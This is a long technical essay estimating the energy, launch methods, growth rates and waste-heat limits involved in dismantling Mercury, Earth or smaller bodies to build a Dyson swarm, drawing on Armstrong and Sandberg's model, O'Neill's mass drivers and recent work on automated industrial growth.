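An ideal rocket wastes less energy than its size suggests. Do the Math gives the share of the exhaust's energy that ends up in the cargo as (ln x)²/(x − 1), where x is the mass ratio. This share peaks at 65 percent when x is about 4.9. It is 56 percent for escape from Earth, 57 percent for Mercury and 40 percent for the Moon. Real rockets are less efficient, partly because of gravity and air resistance on the way up. Low Earth orbit requires a speed of 7.7 km/s, but reaching it takes the equivalent of about 9.5 km/s.

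Propellant is the harder limit. Lifting 2 × 10²⁰ kg off Mercury by rocket would burn about 3 × 10²⁰ kg of propellant. About a seventh of that would be hydrogen, equal to nearly a third of the hydrogen in Earth's oceans, and Mercury has little water. A rocket travelling from the asteroid belt to Earth's orbit needs almost the same mass ratio as one leaving Earth's surface.

*Do the Math* concludes from calculations like these that space resources are stranded. Its example is a metal asteroid one kilometre across, with a mass of 10¹³ kg, on a favourable orbit that needs a velocity change of only 5 km/s. Rockets would need about twice the asteroid's mass in propellant. A solar sail the size of Egypt would take 350 years to move it. Both results assume that the builder moves the whole asteroid at once and manufactures nothing there. They are good reasons not to use rockets for bulk freight, but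 they don't apply to a launcher that stays on the asteroid and throws the material off in small loads.

### Mass drivers

A mass driver uses a line of electric coils to accelerate a bucket, releases the cargo, and brakes the bucket for the next load. Resistance in the coils turns some of the electricity into heat. thequantummilkman assumes that half the energy goes into lifting matter, and calls this more generous than Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption. At that efficiency, escape takes 18 MJ/kg from Mercury and 5.6 MJ/kg from the Moon.

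The length of the track depends on how much acceleration the cargo can stand:

track length = launch energy per kilogram ÷ acceleration

A track that accelerates cargo at 100 times Earth's surface gravity must be 2.9 km long to launch it at escape speed from the Moon and 9.2 km long to do so from Mercury. Launching cargo from Mercury to Earth's orbit takes a 56 km track.

The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed a lunar mass driver in 1974 and built prototypes with Henry Kolm and student volunteers at MIT. David recounts in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon* that later versions suggested a track only 160 metres long would be enough. That length implies an acceleration of about 1,800 times Earth's gravity, which O'Neill's baseball-sized lumps of ore would withstand better than a satellite with thin folding panels.

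O'Neill and Kolm believed that a driver several kilometres long could send 600,000 tons a year to a balance point between Earth and the Moon. Giving that much material the Moon's escape energy takes a steady 54 megawatts, the output of a small power station. But lifting 2 × 10²⁰ kg in a century would take more than three billion such drivers. If each were 3 km long, they would cover the whole Moon, side by side and less than four metres apart. A swarm project would need drivers with many times that capacity, or much more time.

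A velocity error of one centimetre per second at launch puts the cargo roughly 90 km off target after a 105-day trip, so either the cargo or the catcher has to steer.

### What Earth's atmosphere does to a mass driver

Cargo launched from a mass driver on Earth would be fastest at the end of the track, where the air is thickest, whereas a rocket picks up most of its speed where the air is thin. At 11.2 km/s and sea level, the pressure on the cargo's front (½ρv², with air density ρ of 1.2 kg/m³) would be about 750 times normal air pressure, and the air around it would glow as it does around a meteor.

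About 10,300 kg of air lies above each square metre of ground. One of O'Neill's lumps of ore, 7.4 cm across, has only about 150 kg of rock behind each square metre of its cross-section, so it would lose most of its speed in the first 300 metres. A dense shell several metres long could get through the atmosphere if its nose survived. If the track ended on a mountain 5.5 km high, half the air would be below it, but the builder would still have to keep the track in a vacuum and protect the cargo when it entered the open air.

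The Moon and asteroids have almost no atmosphere, and Mercury has only scattered atoms, so a mass driver on any of them can lie flat on the ground and launch thin or fragile cargo at full speed.

The atmosphere would hinder early exports from Earth, but a project large enough to remove the crust could remove the air first. The atmosphere has a mass of about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ kg, so lifting it into space would take 3.2 × 10²⁶ joules, about a five-thousandth of the energy needed to lift the crust. All the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply that much energy in 59 years. Removing the air would kill everything that breathes long before the digging was done.

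### Elevators and scoops

A space elevator is a cable that hangs from orbit to the ground, with electric vehicles climbing it. On Earth, the cable would have to extend beyond 35,800 km, the altitude at which an orbit takes one day. Climbing to that altitude takes about 48 MJ/kg. Beyond it, Earth's rotation pushes the cargo outward and supplies the rest of the energy needed to escape.

The cable has to carry its own weight, so it must thicken towards the top of the climb by a factor of e^(48/s), where s is the material's strength divided by its density, in MJ/kg. For Kevlar, s is about 2.5 and the factor is over 200 million. Only a fibre near the theoretical strength of carbon nanotubes would make the cable practical, and nobody can make one at that length. Damn Interesting, a history website, describes an art project by Christian Waldvogel that ignores this problem and has four elevators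 lift Earth's magma into orbit over millions of years to build a hollow world as wide as Saturn.

A cable for lifting matter off the surface is easier to build on smaller bodies than on Earth, except on Mercury. On the Moon, a Kevlar cable running through the balance point between the Moon and Earth would thicken only about threefold. On Ceres, which turns once in nine hours and has very weak gravity, a steel cable would be strong enough. Mercury takes 59 days to turn, so an orbit matching its spin would be 243,000 km from its centre. The Sun's pull takes over at about 220,000 km, so that orbit is too far out to hang a cable from.

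thequantummilkman suggests a scoop instead. A catapult tosses rock a few hundred metres up, and a heavy metal cup on a long orbit sweeps past and catches it. The rock ends up with about half of the energy that the cup loses, and the other half becomes heat in the cup, well away from the ground. Each kilogram would hit the cup with about 9 MJ, as much as two kilograms of TNT. The post leaves open how large a cup would have to be to survive, and how soon it could fly again.

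### Spinning a planet apart

In Dyson's 1966 scheme, orbiting generators spin the planet until its rock flies off, so no launcher is needed for each load. Freitas says that the currents in the cables around the planet can be tiny, on the order of microamperes per square centimetre, and that fusion rockets firing sideways along the equator could also spin the planet. The generators lose momentum in the process, and it has to be continually restored. Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever happened to Dyson spheres* describes a version in which the satellites run on sunlight.

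Spinning a planet apart loses energy to resistance in the cables and to friction inside the planet as it bulges. Its main weakness is that no rock leaves the equator until the planet is spinning fast enough, which for Earth would take 4.4 × 10³¹ joules, about 18 percent of its binding energy. Spinning Mercury up to the same 100-minute day would take about 3.6 × 10²⁹ joules (½Iω², with I = 0.33MR²). That is roughly 200 times the energy needed to launch the lightest swarm from Mercury with perfect mass drivers, so the method makes sense only if the whole planet is wanted.

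The shape the planet would take is also unclear. Dyson told Web of Stories that the equator would fly away and leave a disc, while thequantummilkman expects a planet to stretch and then split into two bodies circling each other. After such a split, much of the matter would still be in large lumps with their own gravity wells.

Light can also spin up a planet, but inefficiently. thequantummilkman calculates that the Sun's whole output, aimed at one edge of Mercury, would bring the equator to escape speed in about 11 years. This would take about 75,000 times Mercury's binding energy, because light carries very little momentum for its energy.

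### Boiling the rock

A builder could also heat a planet until its rock turned to gas, then let the gas condense in space. Bradbury thought this would be the easiest method to coordinate but suspected it would waste energy.

Boiling a kilogram of iron takes about 8 MJ, nearly as much energy as lifting it off Mercury and almost three times as much as lifting it off the Moon. Boiling also doesn't lift the iron, because its atoms at the boiling point move at about 1.1 km/s on average, well short of Mercury's escape speed of 4.25 km/s. The gas would have to be near 48,000 kelvin for its atoms to match that speed on average, and gas that hot radiates most of its energy as light.

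thequantummilkman finds that iron would average 6 km/s if the whole of the Sun's output fell on Mercury. Average speed falls only with the eighth root of the power, so 1/256 of the output would still give half that speed, and the fastest atoms would escape. They would leave in every direction, each on its own orbit around the Sun, and the builder would have to collect them. On a small asteroid any vapour escapes at once, but there the method spends 8 MJ to avoid a lift that takes less than a joule. It might still be useful for refining.

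### What has flown by late 2026

Of these methods, only rockets have put cargo into orbit. The largest is SpaceX's Starship, a 124-metre methane-fuelled vehicle that first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight. It released 26 communications satellites despite losing one engine on each stage (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026). The next flight, on 13 November, carried another 26. SpaceX planned to catch both stages at the launch tower, but the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). The tower caught the upper stage the following day, the first such catch (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026).

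Starship burns about 5,000 tonnes of methane and oxygen to carry a full load of about 100 tonnes to low orbit. Do the Math gives the energy of that mixture as 11 MJ/kg, so the launch uses about 550 MJ per kilogram of cargo. The physical minimum for an orbit 275 km up is GM/R − GM/2r, where R is Earth's radius and r is the orbit's distance from Earth's centre, or about 33 MJ/kg. Starship uses roughly 17 times that. Most of the difference goes into lifting propellant, heating the exhaust and putting into orbit the ship itself, which is at least as heavy as its cargo.

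Elon Musk told investors in August 2026 that SpaceX's older Falcon rockets launch about 2,500 tons a year, which he put at 80 to 90 percent of the world's total. Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*, reports that Musk wants Starship to reach one million tons a year and eventually ten million. Musk has said hourly flights are two to three years away, and at 100 tonnes each they would come close to the first target. Even at ten million tons a year, launching the lightest Dyson swarm from Earth would take about 20 billion years.

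SpaceX also plans a mass driver on the Moon. Robots would build satellites there from lunar aluminium, titanium and silicon, with chips shipped from Earth. Gerut says a lunar launch takes about a twentieth of the energy of a launch from Earth, which is close to the 22-fold difference in escape energy. The article lists practical difficulties: sharp, electrically charged dust that clings to solar panels, extreme temperature swings and two weeks of darkness at a time.

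Musk has spoken of launching 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year this way, David reports. If satellites delivered 100 watts per kilogram, 500 terawatts of them would weigh five billion tonnes, and launching that much in a year would take more than 8,000 of O'Neill and Kolm's mass drivers. According to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), SpaceX's own filing warned that the company's plans for industry in orbit and on the Moon rest on unproven technology and may never be profitable.

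Several smaller companies are developing mass drivers as well, though present machines can launch only small payloads. cislunarspace.cn's *SpaceX and xAI Propose Lunar Electromagnetic Catapults* (2026) cites a think-tank estimate that a commercial lunar driver could be ready by the mid-2030s with enough money. The most similar machine in use is the electromagnetic catapult on the US Navy's carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. David describes a 2023 report by Robert Peterkin of General Atomics that proposed developing it for the Moon. Aircraft leave a carrier at less than 100 metres per second, so a lunar version would have to give each kilogram more than 500 times as much energy.

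Nobody has yet mined the Moon or an asteroid for building material. According to the Miami Herald, SpaceX's filing lists asteroid mining only as a possible future market. AstroForge, a company that hopes to mine asteroids, launched a scouting probe in February 2025 and soon lost contact with it. So far, spacecraft have brought back only samples for scientists. NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023, and China's Chang'e 6 returned about 1.9 kg from the far side of the Moon in 2024.

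## How collectors repay the energy that launched them

A solar collector launched from Mercury starts returning energy as soon as it is in place, and the builder can use that energy to launch and make the next one. The swarm then pays for most of its own construction. How fast it can grow depends partly on the energy payback time, which is how long a collector must run to return the energy spent on lifting and making it:

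energy payback time = energy spent per kilogram ÷ power returned per kilogram

The power a kilogram returns depends on how thin the collector is. Areal density is the mass of a collector per square metre of its surface, so

power per kilogram = sunlight × efficiency ÷ areal density

In the 1980s, an article in *Space Solar Power Review* estimated that power satellites built from lunar material would have an energy payback time of tens of days.

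### Lifting on its own

The collector in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury has a mass of 3.92 kg per square metre and converts a third of the sunlight it catches into useful power. At Mercury's average distance from the Sun, sunlight is 9,083 W/m², so each kilogram of collector generates 9,083 ÷ 3 ÷ 3.92 = 772 watts. Lifting that kilogram off Mercury took 9.03 MJ, and it generates that much energy in about 3.2 hours.

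The same collector made from Earth's rock and used at Earth's distance from the Sun would receive 1,361 W/m² of sunlight and return 116 watts per kilogram. It would take 6.3 days to recover the 62.6 MJ per kilogram spent on lifting it, 46 times as long as on Mercury. Earth's stronger gravity accounts for a factor of 6.9 and the weaker sunlight for a factor of 6.7.

If the builder spends every joule on new collectors and they start work at once, the swarm's area A grows exponentially:

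A(t) = A₀ × e^(t/P)

Here A₀ is the starting area and P is the payback time, so the swarm becomes 2.7 times larger in each payback time. Reaching a final area A takes P × ln(A/A₀). A swarm that starts with a few hundred square metres takes about 50 payback times to surround the Sun.

Without this loop, the project would take too long to be feasible. Sandberg (2016), in *What is the natural timescale for making a Dyson shell?*, calculated that a factory making two million square metres of solar cells a year would need 140 million billion years to surround the Sun at Earth's distance. A million such factories would still need 140 billion years. Finishing in a century at a constant rate would mean making roughly the area of the Atlantic Ocean every second. Sandberg agreed that this feels absurd but didn't think that ruled it out, because an exponentially growing industry reaches such rates only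 near the end.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model

Armstrong and Sandberg set out their full model in a preprint dated 12 March 2013. Readers who compared it with the published article report that the article cuts the eight-page section containing the model to one paragraph, so anyone checking the numbers needs the preprint.

The model rests on five assumptions:

- The builder starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
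- Collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they catch, after losses in conversion and in beaming it back to Mercury.
- A tenth of the delivered energy lifts material. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing rock, or is lost.
- Turning launched material into collectors and placing them in the right orbits takes five years.
- Half of the planet's mass is suitable for collectors.

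Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to

0.5 × 3.30 × 10²³ kg ÷ 4.21 × 10²² m² = 3.92 kg/m²

As solid iron, this would be a sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the actual collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts, so a lighter design would need much less of the planet than in the model.

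The first array produces about 3 gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors. A tenth of that lifts 33.5 kg of rock a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. If the builder sorts the rock first and launches only the useful part, this load is enough for 1,350 km² of collectors. They come into service during the next five years, and by then each is launching material at the same rate as the first. Armstrong and Sandberg's graph shows power rising in five-year steps that gradually become steady exponential growth. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

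The five years is easy to mistake for a doubling time. It is a delay, and the swarm doubles much faster than that because a collector launches over a thousand times its own mass while the first of that material is still being processed. The growth rate g can be found from

g = (1/P) × e^(−gD)

where D is the delay. Collectors entering service today came from rock launched D years ago, when the swarm was smaller by a factor of e^(−gD). Lifting takes 9.03 MJ/kg and a tenth of the energy, so the full bill is 90 MJ/kg and P is 1.35 days. With D at five years, g is 1.10 a year and the swarm doubles every 7.6 months.

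With one square kilometre of collectors at the start, this calculation gives a last launch after about 31 years, which agrees with the preprint. If the builder also had to launch the useless half of the rock, the last launch would come after about 35 years. Finishing the swarm would take five years longer than dismantling the planet, because the last material still has to be made into collectors. When the last of Mercury is launched, only about 0.3 percent of the collectors are working.

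The same equation shows which assumptions matter. In each row below, the builder starts with one square kilometre of collectors and adds more until they surround the Sun. The collectors have a mass of 3.92 kg/m².

| Case | Payback time | Delay | Doubling time | Last launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, as in the model | 1.35 days | 5 years | 7.6 months | 31 years |
| Mercury, with a tenth of the power | 13.5 days | 5 years | 11.5 months | 50 years |
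| Mercury, with faster processing | 1.35 days | 1 year | 2.0 months | 9 years |
| Earth's rock at Earth's distance | 63 days | 5 years | 17 months | 79 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works. Efficiency does matter little: losing nine tenths of the power adds only 19 years. The delay matters more, since cutting it to one year removes 22 years. The row for Earth keeps their assumption that lifting takes a tenth of the energy, which makes its payback time about two months. This is still much shorter than the five-year delay, so gravity slows the growth but isn't the main limit on it. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, with the same delay, increasing the payback time sevenfold to match Earth's gravity would lengthen the doubling time from 7.6 months to 10.6.

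An earlier version of the plan used longer cycles. Dvorsky (2012), in *How to build a Dyson sphere in five (relatively) easy steps*, reported that Armstrong allowed ten years per cycle for processing and placing material, assumed that 51.9 percent of Mercury's mass was usable, and expected to finish in about four cycles, or 40 years. With that swarm running, dismantling Venus would take about one more year.

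All of these schedules assume that Mercury can absorb the power. By the end of the model, the collectors beam more than 10²³ watts to a shrinking planet, and overheating may limit the work long before that. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the core but don't include heat in their calculation.

### Days instead of decades

Without the delay, the times are much shorter. Bradbury allowed 11 days for Mercury, assuming collectors of 1 kg/m². With the Sun's whole output then available, he expected everything else except Jupiter and Saturn to take about 12 years, Saturn about 60 and Jupiter about 600. He had also written a program to simulate the process.

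An 11-day schedule leaves almost no time for manufacturing. If the swarm grows by a factor of e fifty times in 11 days, each step lasts 5.3 hours. In that time, a collector with a mass of 1 kg/m² and one-third efficiency gathers about 58 MJ per kilogram, enough to lift a kilogram off Mercury and do a fair amount of processing. But mining, refining, assembly and delivery would also have to fit into those 5.3 hours. Replying to Bradbury on the mailing list, Eugene Leitl thought the hard part was dispersing a whole planet without ruining it, since Mercury's surface is already hot.

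Bradbury's times for dismantling the giant planets assume a finished swarm, so they don't depend on how fast the swarm grows. The Sun emits energy equal to Saturn's binding energy (3GM²/5R) in 18 years, so his estimate of 60 years implies that about 30 percent of the sunlight goes into lifting material. His time for Jupiter implies about the same efficiency, as do the Orion's Arm figures. Sandberg attributes one of those figures, 22 days for Earth, to Bradbury.

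Sandberg later did a similar calculation for Earth, again with no delay. He assumed that each square metre of collector has a mass of 1 kg and returns 300 watts, and that each kilogram requires 40.15 MJ (37.5 to lift it and 2.65 to heat and melt the silicon). A collector then returns the energy used on it in 37 hours, and fifty such periods take 78 days. For most of that time the system would still be small, though growing, and the planet would look almost untouched.

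Two of these inputs are too low. The 37.5 MJ/kg is the average for dismantling a whole uniform Earth, but a swarm of 1 kg/m² at Earth's distance would use only about 5 percent of the planet, all from the outside, where lifting takes about 62 MJ/kg. Correcting this raises the time from 78 days to about four months. Silicon also has to be separated from oxygen before it can be melted, which takes at least another 30 MJ/kg and brings the total to six months. Even with both corrections, this kind of growth still takes months, as Sandberg concluded. He added that moving material across a distance similar to that between Earth and the Sun would naturally take about a year, and that he and Armstrong had estimated decades because they assumed slow transport.

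### Lifting compared with manufacture

Launched rock has to be refined before it can be made into collectors, and for most materials the refining takes more energy than launching them off a small planet. Chemistry sets a minimum of 29 MJ/kg for separating aluminium from its oxide and about 30 for separating silicon from silica, compared with about 7 for iron. These figures are the energy that holds each oxide together (1,582 kJ per mole for alumina, 856 for silica) divided by the mass of metal or silicon in it.

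Real factories use more. Smelters need about 50 MJ of electricity per kilogram of aluminium, steel made from ore takes around 20 MJ/kg, and silicon pure enough for solar cells takes roughly 200 MJ/kg. The physicist Damon Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4: Cheap Power* (2026) that the best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the chemical minimum, and that decades of engineering have barely changed this. Lifting a kilogram takes 9 MJ on Mercury and 2.8 MJ on the Moon, less than making any of these materials in practice. On Earth it takes 63 MJ, more than making steel or aluminium.

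Armstrong and Sandberg justified allotting one-tenth of the energy to lifting by noting that chemical bonds hold less than 1 MJ per mole, which for iron is at most 18 MJ/kg. Their model leaves 81 MJ/kg for everything else, which is ample for thin iron mirrors but far too little for swarms made mostly of pure silicon.

The fixed share also gives an unrealistic result for Earth. If lifting from Earth takes 62.6 MJ/kg and that is a tenth of the total, the remaining work takes 563 MJ/kg, but smelting iron doesn't take more energy on a heavier planet. A fairer comparison uses the same 81 MJ/kg for mining, refining and losses at every source, and adds the energy of delivery. The table does this for the same 3.92 kg/m² collector, assuming perfectly efficient launchers and including the energy needed to close the speed gap on arrival.

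| Source and place of use | Power per kilogram | Payback of delivery alone | Payback of delivery and manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's rock near Mercury | 772 W | 3.2 hours | 1.4 days |
| Earth's rock near Mercury | 772 W | 2.1 days | 3.3 days |
| The Moon's rock near Earth | 116 W | 7 hours | 8.4 days |
| Earth's rock near Earth | 116 W | 6.3 days | 14 days |
| Asteroid rock in the belt | 16 W | almost 0 | 59 days |

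Lifting a kilogram of rock off the Moon takes 1/22 of the energy needed on Earth. But near Earth, collectors made from lunar rock recover the energy used to make and launch them only 1.7 times as fast as those made from Earth rock, because manufacture also takes energy. Asteroid rock takes almost no energy to lift, but collectors in the belt are the slowest to recover their energy because sunlight there is weak. Collectors made from Earth rock recover their energy more than four times as fast when sent to Mercury's orbit as when used near Earth. For a builder who wants energy quickly, being close to the Sun can matter more than avoiding a deep gravity well.

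The delivery figures would rise with real launchers. At 50 percent efficiency, for example, a collector near Earth would take about 21 days to collect as much energy as was used to launch it if it were made from Earth's rock, and 8.7 days if it were made from the Moon's.

### The 174-year objection

Alex Knapp at Forbes quickly replied to Dvorsky's article and asked the astronomer Phil Plait about it. Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs, Let’s Solve the Energy Crisis* gives their numbers. Plait estimated that dismantling Mercury would take 2 × 10³⁰ joules and asked how long the collectors would need to collect that much. Knapp's answer was 120 trillion years for the first stage and 174 years for the complete swarm. He argued that anyone who could supply that much energy in advance wouldn't need a Dyson sphere.

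The 174-year figure is about a million times too long. Collecting Plait's 2 × 10³⁰ joules would take about an hour and a half at the Sun's full output, or under five hours at one-third efficiency.

The mistake seems to be in converting units. Knapp's two times differ by a factor of 6.9 × 10¹¹. That factor should equal the area of the finished swarm in square kilometres, since the first stage was one square kilometre. Dvorsky gave a usable mass of 1.7 × 10²³ kg and an areal density of 245 g/m², which makes the area 6.9 × 10²³ m², or 6.9 × 10¹⁷ km². Dividing the figure in square metres by a million twice instead of once would produce Knapp's factor, and would turn an hour and a half into 174 years.

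Rebecca Boyle still repeated the number in her Popular Science article *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy*, and compared the plan to using oil to escape from oil. IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* later gave the number as the time needed to dismantle the planet, which Knapp never calculated.

In the Mercury model, the builder never needs all 2 × 10³⁰ joules at once, so the objection is wrong to assume that the energy must all be available on the first day, even when it uses the right number. The first array supplies 3 gigawatts, and collectors already in orbit supply nearly all the rest. Each collector only has to last long enough to collect the 90 MJ/kg used to launch it, which takes less than a day and a half at Mercury.

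Compounding doesn't reduce the total energy needed. The builder still spends Mercury's full binding energy, plus several times as much on manufacture, and the swarm can't collect more than the Sun gives out. If collectors broke down before gathering enough energy to replace themselves, the swarm would shrink, however the builder scheduled the work. Someone also has to pay for the seed and get it to work unattended.

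World of Weird Things' *why we won’t build a dyson sphere soon* (2012) makes this second kind of objection. It notes that Knapp kept to his energy balance even after someone told him about bootstrapping. It then argues that the plan fails for other reasons: beaming the power back would lose most of it, the initial robots and mining colonies would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and machines that break down far from people are hard to repair.

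Beaming electricity to Earth is a serious problem, but the swarm needs it at Mercury. A beam spreads to a spot whose width is about 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ transmitter width. Over 100 million kilometres, one-centimetre microwaves from a transmitter one kilometre wide would make a spot about 2,400 km across, half the width of Mercury. An infrared laser with a ten-metre mirror would make a spot about 24 km across. Capturing most of the beam is difficult, though no law of physics forbids it. In the second row of the model's table, losing nine tenths of the power delays the last launch by 19 years. Objections about the cost and reliability of the first machines are harder to answer, because no one has built them.

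### How fast an industry could double

Energy payback time sets only an upper limit on how fast an industry can grow. The industry also has to reproduce its mines, smelters, robots and chip factories, which may take longer than reproducing its collectors.

The most detailed calculation so far is Binder's, for solar power on Earth. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it the only public example its authors could think of in which someone takes a specific future technology, states what AI can do, and works out how fast the technology could spread. Binder designed a system for rapid copying. Today's panels take about a year to repay the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panels would last one year and use far less material.

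Including overnight storage and 1,000 km of power lines, building the system would take 0.90 MJ for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system would repay that energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. More than 60 percent of the energy goes into wires and other electrical equipment, and only 17 percent into the panels. If factories made every material with the minimum energy its chemistry requires, the payback time would fall to 3.4 days. Some parts aren't yet in large-scale production, especially the panels' two-layer cells, which use light-absorbing crystals called perovskites.

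The factories need energy too. In a slow-growing economy a smelter spreads its construction energy over decades of output, but when everything doubles in weeks most smelters are only weeks old. Binder includes this with

1/g = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day, 10.4 is the payback time in days if factories were free, and 154 is the burden of building them. Solving for g gives 0.054 a day, which means doubling in 13 days. Adding the time to build factories and process materials makes it 16. His four designs, with and without storage and long power lines, double in 9 to 23 days, and allowing up to 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain keeps them between about ten days and a month.

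Those figures are for an industry limited only by energy. Binder estimates that the whole economy, using today's methods but with robots and computers doing all the work, could grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. Making all energy free would raise the rate only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He expects mining and smelting to keep up with better technology but is less sure about robots and chips, which need long supply chains.

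Growth would also be slower at first. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2: Transition Dynamics*, Binder finds that energy production couldn't double in the first two years after full automation, even if all the extra output went into expansion, because too little of the present economy makes machines. It could double within about four years, and the next doubling would take half as long. Someone who reposted an interview with Binder on the EA Forum (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented there that Binder's work shows that rapid growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

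Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, reaches similar numbers from economic data. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to nearly half the value of their physical capital, so factories making only more factories could double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. A second method starts from robots that earn back their purchase price in about five months. Including the need to build new factories instead of renting existing ones raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human labour bring it back to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and trust the second method less.

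They also expect growth to speed up. In most industries, cumulative production has to double a few times before costs halve, and they estimate that the robots' growth rate would double after their number had doubled one to five times. Suppose the number of robots doubles once a year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first twelve doublings would take 5.6 years. If the doubling time then stayed at about three weeks, the other 38 would take 2.4 years, so all 50 would take eight years.

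Whether doubling times can fall that far is much less certain. Davidson and Hadshar cite fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks, as evidence for a limit of days or weeks. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence by themselves, since nobody knows whether they hold for machines. Sandberg compared a wider range of organisms and machines and found that copying time rises roughly as the fourth root of mass, from about half an hour for the smallest bacteria to 5.6 years for a 100-tonne factory or a tree. Factories that size would take 378 years to turn themselves into the lightest swarm, or less if the parts specialised.

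He also estimated that an ordinary human economy growing at 2 percent a year would take 250 years to get from a small plant to a complete swarm. That looks like a slip. At that rate, an economy takes 50 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, and the swarm needs about fifty such steps, so the answer should be 2,500 years.

Other published plans are much slower than Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes a swarm around Mars that could match humanity's 2019 power use, 18.35 terawatts, within fifty years. The Mercury model passes that level in its eleventh year.

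An industry that begins on Earth has little reason to wait for collectors in space. Binder's ground-based system produces as much energy as it took to build in about ten days, sooner than a collector of the Mercury model's design would if it were made from Earth's rock and placed near Earth, and it requires no launches. But the available land limits its growth. Binder estimates that covering all of Earth's land would provide about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from 18 terawatts. At one doubling a month, the land would be full in less than nine months.

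## Waste heat limits how fast a planet can be dismantled

A mass driver that turns half of its electricity into motion turns the other half into heat. On an airless planet, most of that heat can leave only as radiation, and the amount a surface can radiate depends on its area and temperature:

radiated power = AσT⁴

Here A is the area in square metres, T is the temperature in kelvin (K), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. Doubling the temperature multiplies the radiated power by 16.

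Suppose a fraction η of the energy used on the planet goes into lifting matter. Dismantling a planet with binding energy U then takes U/η joules in total and leaves U(1 − η)/η as heat. If the surface stays at temperature T, the work takes at least

t = U(1 − η)/(ηAσT⁴)

The table gives this minimum for η = 0.5, the efficiency that thequantummilkman assumed.

| Body | At 1,000 K | At 2,000 K | At 3,000 K |
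|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 273,000 years | 17,000 years | 3,400 years |
| Mercury | 13,400 years | 840 years | 170 years |
| Moon | 1,800 years | 114 years | 23 years |
| Ceres | 15 years | 11 months | 68 days |

Even 1,000 K is hot for machinery, since aluminium melts at 933 K. thequantummilkman points out that Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K. The most heat-resistant material known, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 K. thequantummilkman expects the receivers for the beamed power to get hottest, because few materials could stay solid at such temperatures and still work as solar cells. If the Sun's whole output reached Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to be at 97,000 K to radiate it away.

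Efficiency matters as much as temperature. At 90 percent efficiency, the times in the table shrink to one-ninth, so dismantling Mercury at 2,000 K takes 93 years. The times are nine times as long as those in the table if efficiency is only 10 percent. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year model, lifting takes only a tenth of the energy, so anyone following it would want to do most of the refining in space.

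thequantummilkman estimates that the model would reach the heat limit after about two decades. By then it would have launched less than a thousandth of Mercury, because nearly all the lifting comes at the end. Epoch AI still cited the plan's timescale of decades in July 2026, without mentioning heat.

### Why small bodies have the advantage

For a uniform body of density ρ and radius R, gravitational binding energy is proportional to ρ²R⁵ and surface area to R², so the minimum time is proportional to ρ²R³. Earth's radius is 2.61 times Mercury's, which alone makes its minimum time 17.8 times as long. Earth's slightly higher density and its dense core raise the ratio to about 20.

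The rate at which a body can launch matter shows where the R³ comes from. Divide the power available for lifting by the escape energy, (4/3)πGρR²:

launch rate = [η/(1 − η)] × 3σT⁴/(Gρ)

The maximum launch rate does not depend on the planet's radius. A bigger planet has more surface to radiate heat from, but each kilogram takes more energy to lift, and these effects cancel exactly. At 1,000 K and 50 percent efficiency, Mercury and Earth can each launch a little under 5 × 10¹¹ kg a second. Earth takes longer to dismantle because it has more mass.

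If lifting were the main source of heat, a builder could therefore launch a thousand times as much from a thousand small bodies as from one large one. On a small asteroid, however, digging and refining produce far more heat than lifting does.

The table assumes that the planet's surface area is fixed, but a planet shrinks as the builder removes material. If a planet of uniform density stays at the same temperature throughout the job, the launch rate is constant and dismantling takes 5/3 as long as the table gives, or about 1,400 years for Mercury at 2,000 K.

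Removing only part of a planet is much faster. A project on Mercury at 1,000 K could launch the 2 × 10²⁰ kg needed for the lightest swarm in about 13 years.

### Leitl and Bradbury in 1999

Eugene Leitl raised the heat problem as soon as Bradbury claimed that Mercury could be dismantled in 11 days. In his first reply, on 28 July 1999, Bradbury said that how harsh the surface became would depend on how efficiently machines converted the incoming beams. He accepted that power might eventually arrive faster than any technology could cool the planet, and that the builder would then have to vaporise the planet or increase its surface area.

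Leitl doubted that delicate machinery could survive even ten times the power Mercury already receives from the Sun, which is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Ten times that power, spread over the whole globe, would hold the surface near 800 K. At that temperature and 50 percent efficiency, dismantling Mercury would take about 33,000 years.

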